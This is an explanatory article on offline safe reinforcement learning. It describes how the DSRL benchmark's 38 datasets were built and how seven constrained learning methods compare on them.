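# Datasets and benchmarks for offline safe reinforcement learning

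## Learning a constrained policy from logged data

Reinforcement learning trains a controller, called a policy, by trial and error. At each step, the policy receives the state of its surroundings and picks an action, the surroundings change, and a number called the reward measures how well the step went. Over many attempts, training shifts the policy towards actions that bring in more reward. In offline reinforcement learning, the policy learns only from a fixed log of what some earlier controller or person did. Offline safe reinforcement learning adds a second number to each step of the log, the cost, which marks safety violations. The aim is a policy that earns as much reward as it can while its cost stays under a limit.

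The usual testbed for such methods comes from Carnegie Mellon University and Google DeepMind. *Datasets and Benchmarks for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2024) describes the testbed's three packages. FSRL trains the expert policies that generate data, DSRL holds the resulting 38 datasets, and OSRL contains the learning methods to compare.

### Why learn from logs

A car that learns by trial and error has to brake late many times before it learns not to. These mistakes waste some computing time in a simulator, but they can kill people on a public road. Liu and colleagues give this case, trying unknown actions on real roads, as their example of exploration that nobody can carry out.

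Driving logs are easy to collect, since any human-driven car with sensors produces them, and they include bad driving. *Constraints Penalized Q-learning for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Zhan and Zhu, 2021) starts from a batch of records that includes unsafe attempts such as high-speed collisions. These records are worth keeping because a log of only careful trips contains no information about the consequences of tailgating.

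Behaviour cloning, which copies the logged drivers, has an obvious weakness here. Copying every trip includes the reckless ones, while copying only the careful trips produces a policy as slow as the careful drivers. Suppose one driver merges recklessly and then handles the motorway quickly and well, while another merges well and then drives too slowly. We want a policy that merges like the second driver and handles the motorway like the first. Fu, Nachum and colleagues (2020) call this stitching in *D4RL*. Given a log with trips from A to B and trips from B to C, a good learner should work out how to get from A to C. Xu and colleagues apply the idea to safety, arguing that throwing out the unsafe driver's records leaves a policy that stays within the limit but collects too little reward, and that the best result should come from stitching the two sorts of record together.

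### The objective

The formal version of the problem is the constrained Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a rule giving the probability of each next state, a distribution over starting states, a reward function and a cost function. The cost is never negative. One run from start to finish, an episode, gives a trajectory τ, which lists the state, action, reward and cost at every step. The return R(τ) is the sum of the rewards over the episode, and the episodic cost C(τ) is the sum of the costs. Given a cost limit κ, the task is to find the policy π that solves

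maximize E[R(τ)] subject to E[C(τ)] ≤ κ

where E stands for the average over all the trajectories that π would produce. Some authors discount later steps, so that a cost far in the future counts for less than the same cost now. The general form in Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, also allows several cost functions, each with its own limit.

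Because of the expectation in front of C(τ), the limit applies to the average cost over episodes, not to each episode. With a limit of 20, a car that incurs a cost of 20 on every trip satisfies the constraint, and so does a car that incurs no cost on nineteen trips and 400 on the twentieth. The difference would matter to a passenger, so some later work looks at the worst episodes separately.

Xu and colleagues distinguish soft constraints, which limit average cost, from hard constraints, which forbid a violation at any step, and they work on the soft kind. Kushwaha and colleagues list collision avoidance in driving as a standard example of a hard constraint, because the distance to other vehicles must stay above a safety margin at every step. For driving, the benchmark's cap on average cost is therefore a reasonable way to limit time spent speeding or too near the edge of the lane, but an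 odd way to limit crashes.

Most methods for solving the problem turn the limit into a price. They subtract λ times the cost from the reward, where λ is a multiplier, and train the policy on the difference. After each round they adjust the price by a rule like

λ ← λ + α (C − κ)

with C the policy's current average cost and α a small step size, and they never let λ fall below zero. If the policy overspends, violations get dearer and the policy backs off. If it has room to spare, they get cheaper. The rule works well when one can run the policy and measure C. Offline, nobody runs the policy during training, and C has to be an estimate.

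### Distribution shift, and why cost errors do more harm

The estimate is hard to get right because the new policy differs from whatever produced the log, which Fu and colleagues call the behaviour policy and which is usually unknown. As training moves the new policy away from the behaviour policy, the new policy reaches states and takes actions that the log has few or no examples of, a gap known as distribution shift.

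The damage comes from how these methods usually estimate cost. They train a cost critic, a network that takes a state and an action and predicts the total future cost. Its training target for each recorded step is the cost at that step plus the critic's own prediction for the next state and the action the new policy would take there. The log contains the next state but often not that action. If no driver in the log ever overtook on a blind bend, the critic has to extrapolate the cost of overtaking there, perhaps from overtaking on straight roads, which went fine. That estimate then enters the target for the previous step, and so on back through the trip.

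Xu and colleagues point out that a policy trained to maximize estimated value drifts towards actions outside the data whose value the critic overestimates. Online reinforcement learning corrects these errors by trying the actions and observing the results, which an offline learner cannot do. The same problem should arise with cost, because the policy will favor actions with a high estimated return and a low estimated cost, and some of those cost estimates will be low only because the critic is wrong.

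An error in estimated return does limited harm because the learner mostly needs to rank the options correctly, and the absolute values matter less (Lee, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022, *COptiDICE*). For cost, the learner compares the estimate itself with the limit, so its absolute value matters.

Suppose a driving task has a cost limit of 20. Policy A has a true return of 340 and a true cost of 30, while policy B has a true return of 260 and a true cost of 15. B is the right choice because only B meets the limit. Now suppose a method underestimates both A's return and its cost by 12, but estimates B's exactly. The error in return doesn't affect the choice, since A's estimated return of 328 is still well above B's. But A's estimated cost is 18, which is under the limit, so the method picks A, whose true cost is 1.5 times the limit.

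The update rule for λ makes the problem worse. A's true cost gives C − κ = +10, which would raise λ, but the estimated cost gives −2, so training lowers the penalty on a policy that is already far over the limit.

An error in the cost estimate changes whether a policy is judged safe only when the limit lies between the estimate and the true cost. An error of 12 would not matter for a policy with a true cost of 100, which fails either way, or for one with a true cost of 5. Training tends to leave policies near the limit, where such errors are more likely to matter, because slightly more risk usually brings slightly more return and the best solution is therefore close to the limit. Liu and colleagues attribute overly risky policies to cost estimates that are too low, and overly cautious ones, which give up return, to estimates that are too high.

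Lee and colleagues isolated the effect of the behaviour policy's cost in small random problems with 50 states and four actions, repeated 10,000 times. The cost limit was 0.1, and they compared a behaviour policy with a cost of 0.09 to one with a cost of 0.11. With the safe policy, methods that stayed close to the data did fairly well, but a method that built a model of the problem from the log and solved it exactly broke the limit badly when the log was small. With the unsafe policy, every rival method broke the limit severely, since staying close to the data now meant staying close to a policy that violated it. Only their own method, COptiDICE, generally met the limit. It keeps an upper bound on the cost below the limit, which it computes by reweighting the logged steps so that the estimated cost is as high as possible without moving far from the original data.

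In the example above, a safety margin of 5 would raise A's estimated cost from 18 to 23, and A would correctly fail. The same margin would also rule out a policy with a true cost of 17, even if that cost were estimated correctly. This caution lowers return, so someone must choose how large to make the margin.

### The two scores

The benchmark reports a pair of numbers for every policy, one for return and one for cost. Liu and colleagues define them as

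normalized return = (Rπ − rmin) / (rmax − rmin)

normalized cost = Cπ / κ

Here Rπ and Cπ are the average return and average episodic cost of policy π, and rmin and rmax are the lowest and highest returns recorded for the task. The values of rmin and rmax are fixed for each task, even if the dataset is altered. A policy counts as safe if its normalized cost is at most 1, and the best safe policy is the one with the highest normalized return.

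Suppose the lowest and highest returns for the driving task are 100 and 500. Policy A has a normalized return of (340 − 100) / 400 = 0.60 and a normalized cost of 30 / 20 = 1.5. Policy B's values are 0.40 and 0.75. B ranks higher despite its lower return because A exceeds the cost limit. With the critic's estimate of A's cost, A's normalized cost would have been 0.9, and A would have passed as safe. The benchmark avoids this by running each finished policy in a simulator and measuring both return and cost, so the critic's errors do not carry over into the scores.

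Either score can fall outside the range from 0 to 1. On a task in which a simulated two-legged runner must keep to a speed limit, Liu and colleagues report a method with a normalized return of 1.05 and a normalized cost of 18.21, so its return was better than the best on record but its cost was about eighteen times the limit. (Each figure is an average over three cost limits.) On a similar task with a four-legged robot, another method had a cost of 0 and a return of −1.01, far below the worst return on record. That policy is safe by the rule above but useless, which is why return has to be scored as well.

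The return score is based on D4RL's, in which Fu and colleagues scored a random agent's return as 0 and an expert's as 100. The formulas changed slightly between versions of the benchmark paper. In the preprint, Liu, Guo and colleagues (2023) multiplied the return score by 100, though they reported results on a 0-to-1 scale, and added a small constant ε to the numerator and denominator of the cost ratio, making it (Cπ + ε) / (κ + ε). The 2024 version uses ε only when the limit is zero, to avoid dividing by zero. For any other limit, ε moves scores slightly towards 1 but never past it, so both versions classify the same policies as safe.

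### Testing before 2023

Offline reinforcement learning without a cost limit already had a common benchmark, D4RL, which Fu and colleagues released in 2020 because researchers were testing on whatever data they had, mostly left over from their own training runs. D4RL covers robots, mazes and two kinds of driving. In the first, autonomous cars try to keep traffic flowing round a ring road or through a merge, and the data come from a standard mathematical model of human driving or from random acceleration. In the second, a car in the CARLA simulator follows a lane or navigates a small town using only camera images, and the data come from hand-written controllers that steer round other cars and keep to the lane.

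D4RL includes careful driving, but its records have no column for cost. Each step gives the state, action, next state and reward, so a near miss looks like any other step unless the reward happens to reflect it. D4RL is still widely distributed. *Minari* (2026), a public library of reinforcement learning data, lists 31 D4RL datasets among the 338 it hosts.

Fu and colleagues also explain why they tested policies in simulators, even though the point of offline learning is to use real logs. The alternative was off-policy evaluation, which estimates a new policy's return from the log alone, and they judged it too unreliable. A 2017 competition on placing advertisements scored entries this way on an enormous dataset, and the noise was so large that the top entries were statistically indistinguishable from the baseline. The safety benchmark follows them in testing by simulation.

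Anyone who proposed a method with a cost limit before 2023 therefore had to make the test as well as the method. Two of the best-known early methods are CPQ, from Xu and colleagues, which teaches the cost critic to treat actions outside the data as unsafe, and COptiDICE. The data their authors used look like this:

| | CPQ, Xu and colleagues | COptiDICE, Lee and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated robots | Hopper, HalfCheetah, Walker2d | Cartpole, Walker, Quadruped, Humanoid |
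| Cost per step | Torque applied to the joints, to spare the motors | 1 for breaking the task's rule on position, joint speed or joint angle |
| Source of data | Half from a safe policy, half from an unsafe one; 2 million steps | Saved checkpoints of a constrained learner; 1,000 or 5,000 episodes, 80% within the limit in the main test |
| Limit | 30, on the discounted total | 0.1 or 0.3, on the average per step |
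| Compared with | Two offline learners with a cost penalty added, one earlier constrained method, copying of the safe data | Copying, one unconstrained offline learner, the same learner with a cost penalty added |

The two sets of tasks are barely comparable. Both include a two-legged walker, but one constrains its torque and the other its joint speed, and a limit of 30 on one scale cannot be converted to the other, where the limit is 0.1. Neither paper compares the two methods. Lee and colleagues mention CPQ as concurrent work but leave it out of their comparison, noting that they had no standard dataset and no published method for continuous actions to compare against.

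The mix of data would have mattered even with the same robot and the same rule. Lee and colleagues varied the share of safe trajectories for their walker from 80% to 50% to 20%, and the returns and costs of all the methods rose together as the share fell. A method could therefore look safe or unsafe depending on the share of safe trajectories its authors chose. Each paper reported that its own method beat the alternatives, and a reader in 2022 could not tell which of the two to prefer.

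Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026) claim in *Q-learning Penalized Transformer for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* that their method beats strong earlier methods across all 38 DSRL tasks. The data and scores are public, so others can check the claim under the same conditions.

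## How the DSRL datasets were built and what they cover

For most of the 38 tasks, Liu and colleagues trained controllers by trial and error in a simulator, let them break the safety rules while they learned, and saved the episodes. No human drove the cars in the driving tasks, and the risky trials that offline learning is meant to avoid on real roads took place in simulation.

The DSRL paper uses a cost-return plot to assess a collection of episodes. Each trajectory is one point, with its episodic cost on the horizontal axis and its return on the vertical. Widely spread points show that the data contain many different trade-offs between safety and reward, while tightly clustered points show that the episodes had similar costs and returns. Most steps of the pipeline are meant to spread points across this plot.

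### Training against a moving limit

The controllers come from FSRL, which implements seven algorithms that learn by trial and error under a cost limit. Four of them take a standard learner (PPO, TRPO, DDPG or SAC) and add the method from the last section, in which a multiplier λ turns cost into a penalty. CPO and FOCOPS solve a small constrained optimization problem at every update, CPO with a second-order method and FOCOPS with a first-order one. CVPO treats the search for a safe policy as probabilistic inference.

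The four pricing methods don't use the simple rule for λ. Under that rule the price keeps climbing for as long as the policy overspends, so it peaks just as the cost gets back down to the limit. The policy then turns far too cautious, the price falls, and the cost swings up again. FSRL borrows a fix from control engineering, the PID controller. *Constrained Decision Transformer for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023), an earlier paper by several of the same researchers, gives it as

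λ = kP e + kI max(0, Σe) + kD max(0, e − e′)

where e is the current excess over the limit, C − κ, Σe is the running total of the excesses so far, e′ is the excess one round earlier, and the three k's are constants. The first term vanishes as soon as the cost is back at the limit, and the last one raises the price early, while the cost is still climbing.

Liu and colleagues gradually raise or lower the cost limit while training the expert, because an expert trained for one limit would produce episodes that cluster around one cost. The 2023 paper gives one such schedule for CarCircle, a task in which a small car drives round a circle. Training lasts 210 rounds. The limit stays at 5 for the first 50 rounds, then rises by 0.5 a round until it reaches 80 at round 200. The training program saves the episodes from every round, so the "expert" data also include attempts from when the car could barely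 steer.

If the cost limit rises during training, the car drives poorly in the early rounds, when the limit is tight, and well in the late ones, when it is loose. The low-cost episodes therefore look worse than they need to. If the limit falls instead, the car is already skilled by the time the limit is tight. The DSRL collection uses both rising and falling limits.

The second technique is to keep the policy's actions from becoming too predictable. In each state, most of these policies compute an average action and a standard deviation, then draw the actual action from a normal distribution. The standard deviation normally shrinks during training, and a policy that always does nearly the same thing has little chance of finding out what a new limit would allow. Liu and colleagues therefore keep the standard deviation at or above e⁻², or about 0.14. If a car's steering command runs from −1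 to 1, its steering still varies randomly late in training, with a standard deviation of at least 7% of the full range.

FSRL's developers emphasize tuning. On their project page, they note that an earlier, widely copied version of CPO failed to meet its own constraints, and they claim that theirs meets them in most tasks. Meeting the constraints matters much more for comparing algorithms than for collecting data, because an expert that exceeds its limit still supplies usable trajectories. Some overshooting is likely anyway. Gronauer (2022), in *Bullet-Safety-Gym*, tested four constrained algorithms on 16 simulated tasks and found no setting that kept costs within their limits on all of them.

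### Thinning the crowded regions

Merging all these runs gives a large, unbalanced pool, because a policy can produce nearly identical episodes for hundreds of rounds. A density filter then removes some episodes from the crowded parts of the cost-return plot. The exact procedure is in the FSRL source code.

The filter keeps a chosen number of trajectories, n. It divides the plot into a grid with √n cells (rounded up) along each side, spanning the lowest to highest values in the pool, and keeps one trajectory from every occupied cell. If that yields fewer than n, it repeatedly picks a random cell that still has trajectories left and takes one more, until it has n. Each of these cells is equally likely to be picked, however many trajectories it has left.

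Suppose the pool holds 200 trajectories and n is 100, which gives a ten-by-ten grid. One policy produced 150 similar trajectories that all fall in one cell, and the other 50 are scattered over 30 cells. The first pass keeps one trajectory from each of the 31 occupied cells. The remaining 69 picks take the rest of the scattered trajectories and then draw from the crowded cell. The final dataset contains about 50 trajectories from each group, so the share from the crowded cell falls from 75% to about 50%.

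Liu and colleagues apply the filter twice, once during collection, mainly to save memory, and again after merging. By default, the collection program waits until it has twice as many trajectories as it should keep, then thins them.

The filter compares trajectories only by total return and cost, so two episodes with the same totals count as duplicates even if their states and actions are quite different. Liu and colleagues concede that some of the discarded trajectories may not be redundant, but say that enough variety remains to solve the tasks. That may well be true of the tasks they chose, but a plot of total return and cost can't establish it.

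The filter also changes how often events appear in the data, so readers can't infer the behaviour policy's risk from a DSRL dataset. In a real driving log, the share of trips with a near miss roughly measures how risky the driver is, but the equivalent share in a DSRL dataset depends on the shape of the grid and the value of n.

### Driving data from a hand-written driver

Liu and colleagues collected the nine driving datasets in MetaDrive, a self-driving simulator, using a rule-based controller called the Intelligent Driver Model instead of trained experts. The controller sets the car's speed mainly from the gap to the vehicle ahead, with a few adjustable parameters for how closely it follows and how hard it accelerates. They varied these parameters to get drivers from timid to aggressive. There is one dataset for each combination of three road layouts (easy, medium and hard) and three traffic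 densities (sparse, mean and dense), and each has 1,000 trajectories.

The car incurs cost when it collides, leaves the road or goes too fast. The dataset stores one cost number per step, so a learner can't tell from the total whether an episode contained a crash or a spell of speeding, and the two count the same toward a limit on average cost. The reward, however, encourages speed, which can incur cost. According to MetaDrive's *Reward, Cost, Termination, and Step Information*, the simulator's standard reward combines progress along the lane, current speed as a fraction of 80 km/h, and a one-time amount at the end of the episode.

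This dataset is closer to a real driving log than the others, since no learning agent was exploring during data collection. It is also narrower, because all the drivers follow the same few rules with different settings, so manoeuvres that those rules never produce are missing however aggressive the driver is.

### Three simulators and 38 datasets

The other 29 datasets come from two collections of simulated robot tasks, Safety-Gymnasium and Bullet-Safety-Gym. Safety-Gymnasium is based on OpenAI's *Safety Gym*, in which a robot has to cross a cluttered space and incurs a cost for running into the clutter. In Goal the robot travels to a target, in Button it presses the right button, and in Push it moves a box to a marked spot, each at two levels of difficulty. The Circle task resembles CarCircle, and the Velocity tasks reward legged or swimming robots for moving forward but add a cost when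 they exceed a speed limit. Bullet-Safety-Gym has shorter episodes and four robots, called Ball, Car, Drone and Ant. DSRL uses its Run and Circle tasks but not Gather and Reach, where the robot has to avoid bombs or obstacles.

| Simulator | Tasks | Datasets | Steps per episode, at most | Trajectories | Maximum episodic cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety-Gymnasium | Goal, Button, Push | 12 | 1,000 | 36,106 | 100 to 300 |
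| Safety-Gymnasium | Circle | 4 | 500 | 4,204 | 200 to 400 |
| Safety-Gymnasium | Velocity | 5 | 1,000 | 11,399 | 200 to 300 |
| Bullet-Safety-Gym | Run | 4 | 100 to 200 | 5,397 | 40 to 150 |
| Bullet-Safety-Gym | Circle | 4 | 200 to 500 | 9,987 | 80 to 200 |
| MetaDrive | Driving | 9 | 1,000 | 9,000 | 50 or 85 |

The counts are sums of the per-task figures in Liu and colleagues' appendix. The eight Bullet-Safety-Gym datasets add up to 15,384 trajectories, but the overview in the main text gives 14,498. The difference of 886 is exactly the size of the BallCircle dataset, so the overview total most likely leaves it out. Including it brings the full collection to 76,093 trajectories rather than 75,207, and both totals fit the paper's "over 75000".

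Trajectory counts are a poor guide to the amount of data because episode lengths vary widely. Bullet-Safety-Gym supplies about a fifth of the trajectories but at most 5 million of the roughly 64 million steps. The number of trajectories also varies by task within Bullet-Safety-Gym, with 5,728 for AntCircle and 651 for CarRun.

All 38 maximum costs are multiples of 5, and 27 are multiples of 50, which would be odd for measured maxima. They may be rounded. But FSRL's storage code lets the user set a minimum and maximum cost and drops any trajectory outside that range, so the figures may well be caps that someone chose by hand. If so, the datasets omit the episodes with the highest costs, and an algorithm trained on them has to extrapolate beyond the cap.

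### One dataset in detail

CarCircle, the Bullet-Safety-Gym version, has 1,450 trajectories of up to 300 steps and a maximum episodic cost of 100. (Safety-Gymnasium has its own CarCircle tasks, with 500 steps and a maximum of 250 or 400, and the similar names are easy to confuse.)

At each step, the policy receives eight numbers describing the four-wheeled car's situation and outputs a target wheel speed and a target steering angle. Gronauer's reward increases with the car's speed and its closeness to the circle it should follow. Two straight boundaries cut across the circle, and the car incurs a cost whenever it is outside them. The car therefore collects the most reward by following the whole circle at speed, but this violates the constraint on every lap. To avoid the cost, it has to leave the circle wherever the circle extends past the boundaries.

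In Gronauer's own tests, a learner that ignored cost reached 5.49 times the cost limit. The best constrained learner stayed at 0.89 times the limit and earned 76% as much return as the one that ignored cost.

Loading the data takes a few lines of Python:

```
import gymnasium as gym
import dsrl
env = gym.make("OfflineCarCircle-v0")
data = env.get_dataset()
```

The first call downloads the file and stores it on disk. The result is a set of seven arrays, which the project page of DSRL describes. If N is the total number of steps, which for CarCircle is at most 1,450 × 300 = 435,000, then the arrays are

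- `observations` and `next_observations`, the state before and after each step, each with N rows of eight numbers
- `actions`, with N rows of two numbers
- `rewards` and `costs`, with one number per step
- `terminals` and `timeouts`, with one true-or-false flag per step.

The DSRL datasets use D4RL's format with costs added. They don't label episodes, so a program must split the arrays wherever the terminal or timeout flag is true, then sum the costs within each episode to get its total cost.

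A terminal flag means the episode really ended, for instance because a robot fell over, so a cost critic has no future cost to predict. A timeout flag means only that the episode reached its 300-step limit. The car was still moving and might have left the boundary at step 301, so a critic that treats the timeout as a true ending will learn that the last steps are safer than they are.

The arrays don't identify the algorithm that produced each step or give the limit at the time. The behaviour policy is therefore unknown to the learner, as it would be with a real log, but here it is a mixture of many half-trained and fully trained controllers.

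The same `env` object is also the simulator. After training, a user can run the policy in it and use `env` to compute the normalized return and cost.

### Where luck hides the trade-off

In CarCircle, as expected, the best return among episodes with a cost near 50 is generally higher than the best among episodes with a cost near 5. Liu and colleagues find this pattern most clearly in the Bullet-Safety-Gym and Velocity tasks, where the starting state and motion involve little randomness. Apart from randomness in its own actions, a policy gets nearly the same return and cost each time it runs one of these tasks, so each point on the cost-return plot reflects the policy that produced it.

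CarRun is an exception. *Constrained Decision Transformer for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* attributes its flat plot to the ease of the task, in which the constraint hardly limits the car's reward. Gronauer's results suggest that the range of the data also plays a part. They show a steep trade-off on CarRun, where his unconstrained learner reached 19.4 times the cost limit and the constrained ones earned about a fifth of its return. The CarRun dataset has a maximum cost of 40, the lowest in the collection, so it may contain too little high-cost driving to show this trade-off. The two groups may not have used identical settings.

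In Goal, Button and Push the slope largely disappears because each episode starts from a new random layout, and sometimes the robot happens to have a clear path to the goal. Suppose a robot heads straight for the goal and ignores the hazards. In one layout out of twenty it meets a clear path and collects a return of 25 at no cost, while in the other nineteen it incurs a cost of 60. Its average cost is 57, far above a limit of 20. But one episode in twenty puts a point in the top left corner of the plot, above the points from a careful robot with a return of 15. The safe trajectories with the highest returns in such a dataset can therefore come from an unsafe policy.

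Liu and colleagues call these starts "lucky". They note that the trade-off is still visible in the experts' training curves, which average each policy over several episodes. It disappears in plots of single episodes.

A random start alone may not cause the problem. According to the Safety-Gymnasium documentation, the robot in its Circle task also starts at a random heading, yet Liu and colleagues don't give Circle as an example of the effect. Circle has no clutter between the robot and its reward, and 500 steps leave plenty of time to recover from a bad heading. MetaDrive randomizes the surrounding traffic and the map, but most of its plots still slope upwards.

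The density filter makes lucky episodes more common than they were in the original data. They lie in a sparse corner of the plot, and because the filter is equally likely to pick from any cell, it keeps a larger share of the episodes in sparse cells than in crowded ones. If the straight-line robot above runs 400 episodes, 20 of them are lucky. If the other 380 fall in a few cells, thinning the pool to 100 keeps practically all of the 20, and their share rises from 5% to 20%. Unusually bad episodes also become more common, so the net effect on a cost estimate could go either way. The effect should be smaller when the robot's sensors reveal the layout, because a learner can then tell a clear path from a blocked one, and larger when the luck is invisible, as when another driver happens to brake a second later.

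A learner that copies only the low-cost trajectories is the most easily misled by lucky ones, because it can't tell whether a low cost came from caution or luck. The benchmark also includes a tool that adds fake lucky trajectories to the data, to test how easily each method is misled.

### Spread of outcomes and coverage of situations

Because the trajectories are spread evenly over the cost-return plot, each dataset has some on both sides of any cost limit well inside its range, so researchers can test the same data under several limits. The trajectories over the limit provide the violations needed to train a cost critic. In the deterministic tasks, the best trajectory under the limit is a fair indication of the return a safe policy can achieve.

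The plot of cost against return doesn't show which situations the data contain. Two CarCircle episodes with the same cost of 20 and the same return occupy the same point, even if the car goes out of bounds once for a long stretch in one and briefly clips the boundary on every lap in the other. An agent can learn how to get back from far outside only from the first episode, which the filter may have removed.

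Distribution shift, which makes cost estimates unreliable, concerns states and actions, so a dataset can have a hundred evenly spaced episodic costs and still suffer from it. The minimum level of randomness probably helps more than the density filter because it varies the actions, but only slightly around the usual ones. No step in the pipeline makes a car try a hard turn on a stretch where every expert went straight.

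The records a company or hospital could learn from rarely resemble a DSRL dataset. If a warehouse had logs from one cautious operator who had run the same robot for three years, those trajectories would form a small cluster at low cost and moderate return on the cost-return plot. They would contain few violations, so a cost critic would have little data just beyond the cluster, where a policy has to go to outperform the operator. They would also contain no examples of better performance to copy. The DSRL datasets, apart from the driving ones, contain both violations and high-return trajectories, because the algorithms that generated them could try anything and searched for high returns under a series of cost limits.

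Since the experts trained under limits spanning the whole range, the data for a deterministic task probably contain good trajectories close to whatever limit the tester picks. A method can then do well by finding and imitating those trajectories, without stitching together pieces of safe and unsafe behaviour, which Xu and colleagues hoped methods would do. On the warehouse log, the same method would at best reproduce the cautious operator's behaviour.

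## Seven methods compared on 38 tasks with OSRL

The third package, OSRL, contains training code for seven offline methods, and Liu and colleagues ran all of them on the 38 datasets. BC-All and BC-Safe copy logged actions. BCQ-Lag, BEAR-Lag and CPQ train a cost critic, COptiDICE reweights the logged data, and CDT is a sequence model. The methods differ mainly in how they use the cost limit during training.

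### Copying the logged actions

BC-All trains a network π to minimize the average of

‖π(s) − a‖²

over every logged step, where a is the action in the log for state s. Reward and cost play no part, so changing the limit changes nothing, and the policy is about as risky as the mixture of controllers that produced the data.

BC-Safe uses the same loss but first discards every trajectory whose episodic cost exceeds κ, which leaves a margin below the limit. If κ is 20 and the remaining trajectories have costs spread evenly from 0 to 20, a policy that imitates them perfectly has an average cost of 10, or a normalized cost of 0.5. DSRL's density filter spreads trajectories over the cost range, so the margin should often be about this size.

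A policy trained only on safe trajectories can still break the limit, because a small steering error can take the car to a position that no logged trajectory passed through. There the network has nothing to copy and may make a larger error. Koirala, Jiang and colleagues (2024) point out in *Latent Safety-Constrained Policy Approach for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* that BC-Safe also needs enough safe trajectories to learn from and has to start training again on newly filtered data whenever the limit changes.

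### Putting a price on estimated cost

BCQ-Lag and BEAR-Lag build on BCQ and BEAR, two offline learners that maximize return without a cost limit. Both train a generator network (a conditional variational autoencoder) to produce actions like those in the log for a given state. BCQ's policy can only make small adjustments to the generator's actions. BEAR's policy chooses its own actions but pays a penalty when they differ from the generator's by more than a set tolerance.

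The "Lag" versions add a cost critic and the multiplier λ. They train the policy to minimize the average of

−Qr(s, π(s)) + λ (Qc(s, π(s)) − κ′)

where Qr and Qc are the critics' estimates of future return and future cost, and κ′ is the cost limit converted to the critic's scale. The conversion is necessary because the benchmark's limit applies to an undiscounted total, whereas a critic usually discounts future costs by a factor γ per step. Guo, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Reward-Safety Balance in Offline Safe RL via Diffusion Regularization*, convert by multiplying the critic's estimate by (1 − γ) and by the episode length. With γ = 0.99 and 1,000 steps the factor is 10, so a limit of 20 becomes a κ′ of 2. An error of 1 in the critic's output then corresponds to 10 in episodic cost, half the limit.

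The multiplier follows the same PID rule as in FSRL's experts, except that the excess e is now the critic's cost estimate, rather than a measured cost, minus κ′. In their preprint, Liu and colleagues list kP = 0.1, kI = 0.003 and kD = 0.001. If the estimate stays 5 above κ′ for 100 updates, λ reaches 0.1 × 5 + 0.003 × 500 = 2, and training then weighs one unit of estimated cost as heavily as two units of estimated return. If the estimate is 1 below κ′ from the start, λ stays at zero and the policy trains on return alone, whatever its true cost.

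### Treating unfamiliar actions as costly

CPQ, from Xu and colleagues, has no multiplier. It also trains a generator network, but uses it to detect actions that look unlike the logged ones. Its cost critic minimizes

(Qc(s, a) − [c + γ Qc(s′, a′)])² − α Qc(s, ã)

where s′ is the next logged state, a′ is the policy's action there, ã is an unfamiliar action and α is a constant. The first term is the usual critic loss. The second pushes up the estimated cost of unfamiliar actions, so overtaking on a blind bend looks dangerous to the learner even if nobody in the log ever tried it.

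A switch applies the limit. It equals 1 if the estimated cost of an action is at most κ′ and 0 otherwise. The reward critic's target is r + γ × switch × Qr(s′, a′), and the policy maximizes switch × Qr(s, π(s)). An action with an estimated cost above κ′ therefore counts as having zero value, however much return it would bring.

This design can become too cautious. Because the cost critic is a single network, raising its output for unfamiliar actions also tends to raise it for similar logged actions. If the estimates exceed κ′ nearly everywhere, the switch is 0 nearly everywhere and the policy has nothing left to maximize. Koirala and colleagues similarly argue that penalizing unfamiliar actions during critic training can distort the value estimates.

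### Reweighting the log

COptiDICE, from Lee and colleagues, learns a weight w(s, a) for each logged step, the ratio of how often the new policy should visit that state and action to how often the log does. It maximizes the weighted average reward, minus a penalty for weights far from 1, while keeping the weighted average cost within the limit. It then trains the policy to imitate the logged actions by maximizing the average of w(s, a) log π(a | s).

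Suppose a log has 100 steps, of which 20 have a cost of 1 and 80 have a cost of 0, so the average cost is 0.2 per step. Giving the 20 steps a weight of 0.5 and the others a weight of 1.125 lowers the average to 0.1, because the weights still add up to 100 and the total weighted cost falls to 10. The weights must also be consistent over time, which further constraints in the optimization enforce. For example, if a car can reach a fast stretch of road only through a risky merge, the fast stretch can't have a high weight while the merge has a weight of zero.

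COptiDICE does not need to estimate the cost of actions missing from the log, but it can still go wrong if the final copying step fails to reproduce the behaviour the weights describe.

CDT, the Constrained Decision Transformer, predicts actions from the recent history together with a target return and a target cost.

### How the test worked

Earlier studies usually tested each method at one cost limit. Liu and colleagues used three per dataset, which their preprint lists as 10, 20 and 40 for Bullet-Safety-Gym and MetaDrive and 20, 40 and 80 for Safety-Gymnasium. For each limit, they trained with three random seeds and ran each final policy for 20 episodes in the simulator. Each reported score is therefore an average over 180 episodes.

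A method that needs retraining at every limit requires 38 × 3 × 3 = 342 policies. CDT takes the target cost as an input, so it needs no retraining. The experiments took more than 50,000 CPU hours and 800 GPU hours in total.

Using the final version of each policy makes the test stricter. A policy's cost can rise and fall during training, and picking the best-scoring version would require running policies in the simulator, which is impossible with only a log. Liu and colleagues did use the simulator to tune the methods' settings. They first tuned the learners with no cost limit, then searched for the best safety settings, such as the size of the cost penalty, at a limit of 40. That is the loosest of the three limits on Bullet-Safety-Gym and MetaDrive, so the settings may suit the tighter limits less well.

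Liu and colleagues also report standard deviations, but these combine differences between episodes, seeds and limits, so they are a poor measure of how much one policy's cost varies from run to run.

### Group averages and passes

The table below shows average normalized return and cost, in that order, for each group of tasks in the 2024 paper. The last two columns, taken from the paper's task-by-task results, give the number of tasks on which the method's average cost was at most 1 and its highest average cost on any task.

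| Method | Safety-Gymnasium, 21 tasks | Bullet-Safety-Gym, 8 tasks | MetaDrive, 9 tasks | Tasks passed, of 38 | Highest cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BC-All | 0.46 / 3.03 | 0.64 / 3.36 | 0.42 / 2.06 | 7 | 13.10 |
| BC-Safe | 0.34 / 0.75 | 0.52 / 0.82 | 0.18 / 0.58 | 31 | 3.38 |
| CDT | 0.54 / 1.06 | 0.68 / 1.04 | 0.42 / 0.80 | 21 | 2.53 |
| BCQ-Lag | 0.50 / 3.29 | 0.74 / 3.11 | 0.54 / 2.05 | 8 | 18.21 |
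| BEAR-Lag | 0.39 / 2.70 | 0.48 / 3.80 | 0.02 / 0.39 | 14 | 7.78 |
| CPQ | 0.27 / 2.79 | 0.33 / 1.12 | −0.06 / 0.06 | 20 | 12.51 |
| COptiDICE | 0.37 / 2.65 | 0.55 / 2.55 | 0.58 / 2.77 | 8 | 8.61 |

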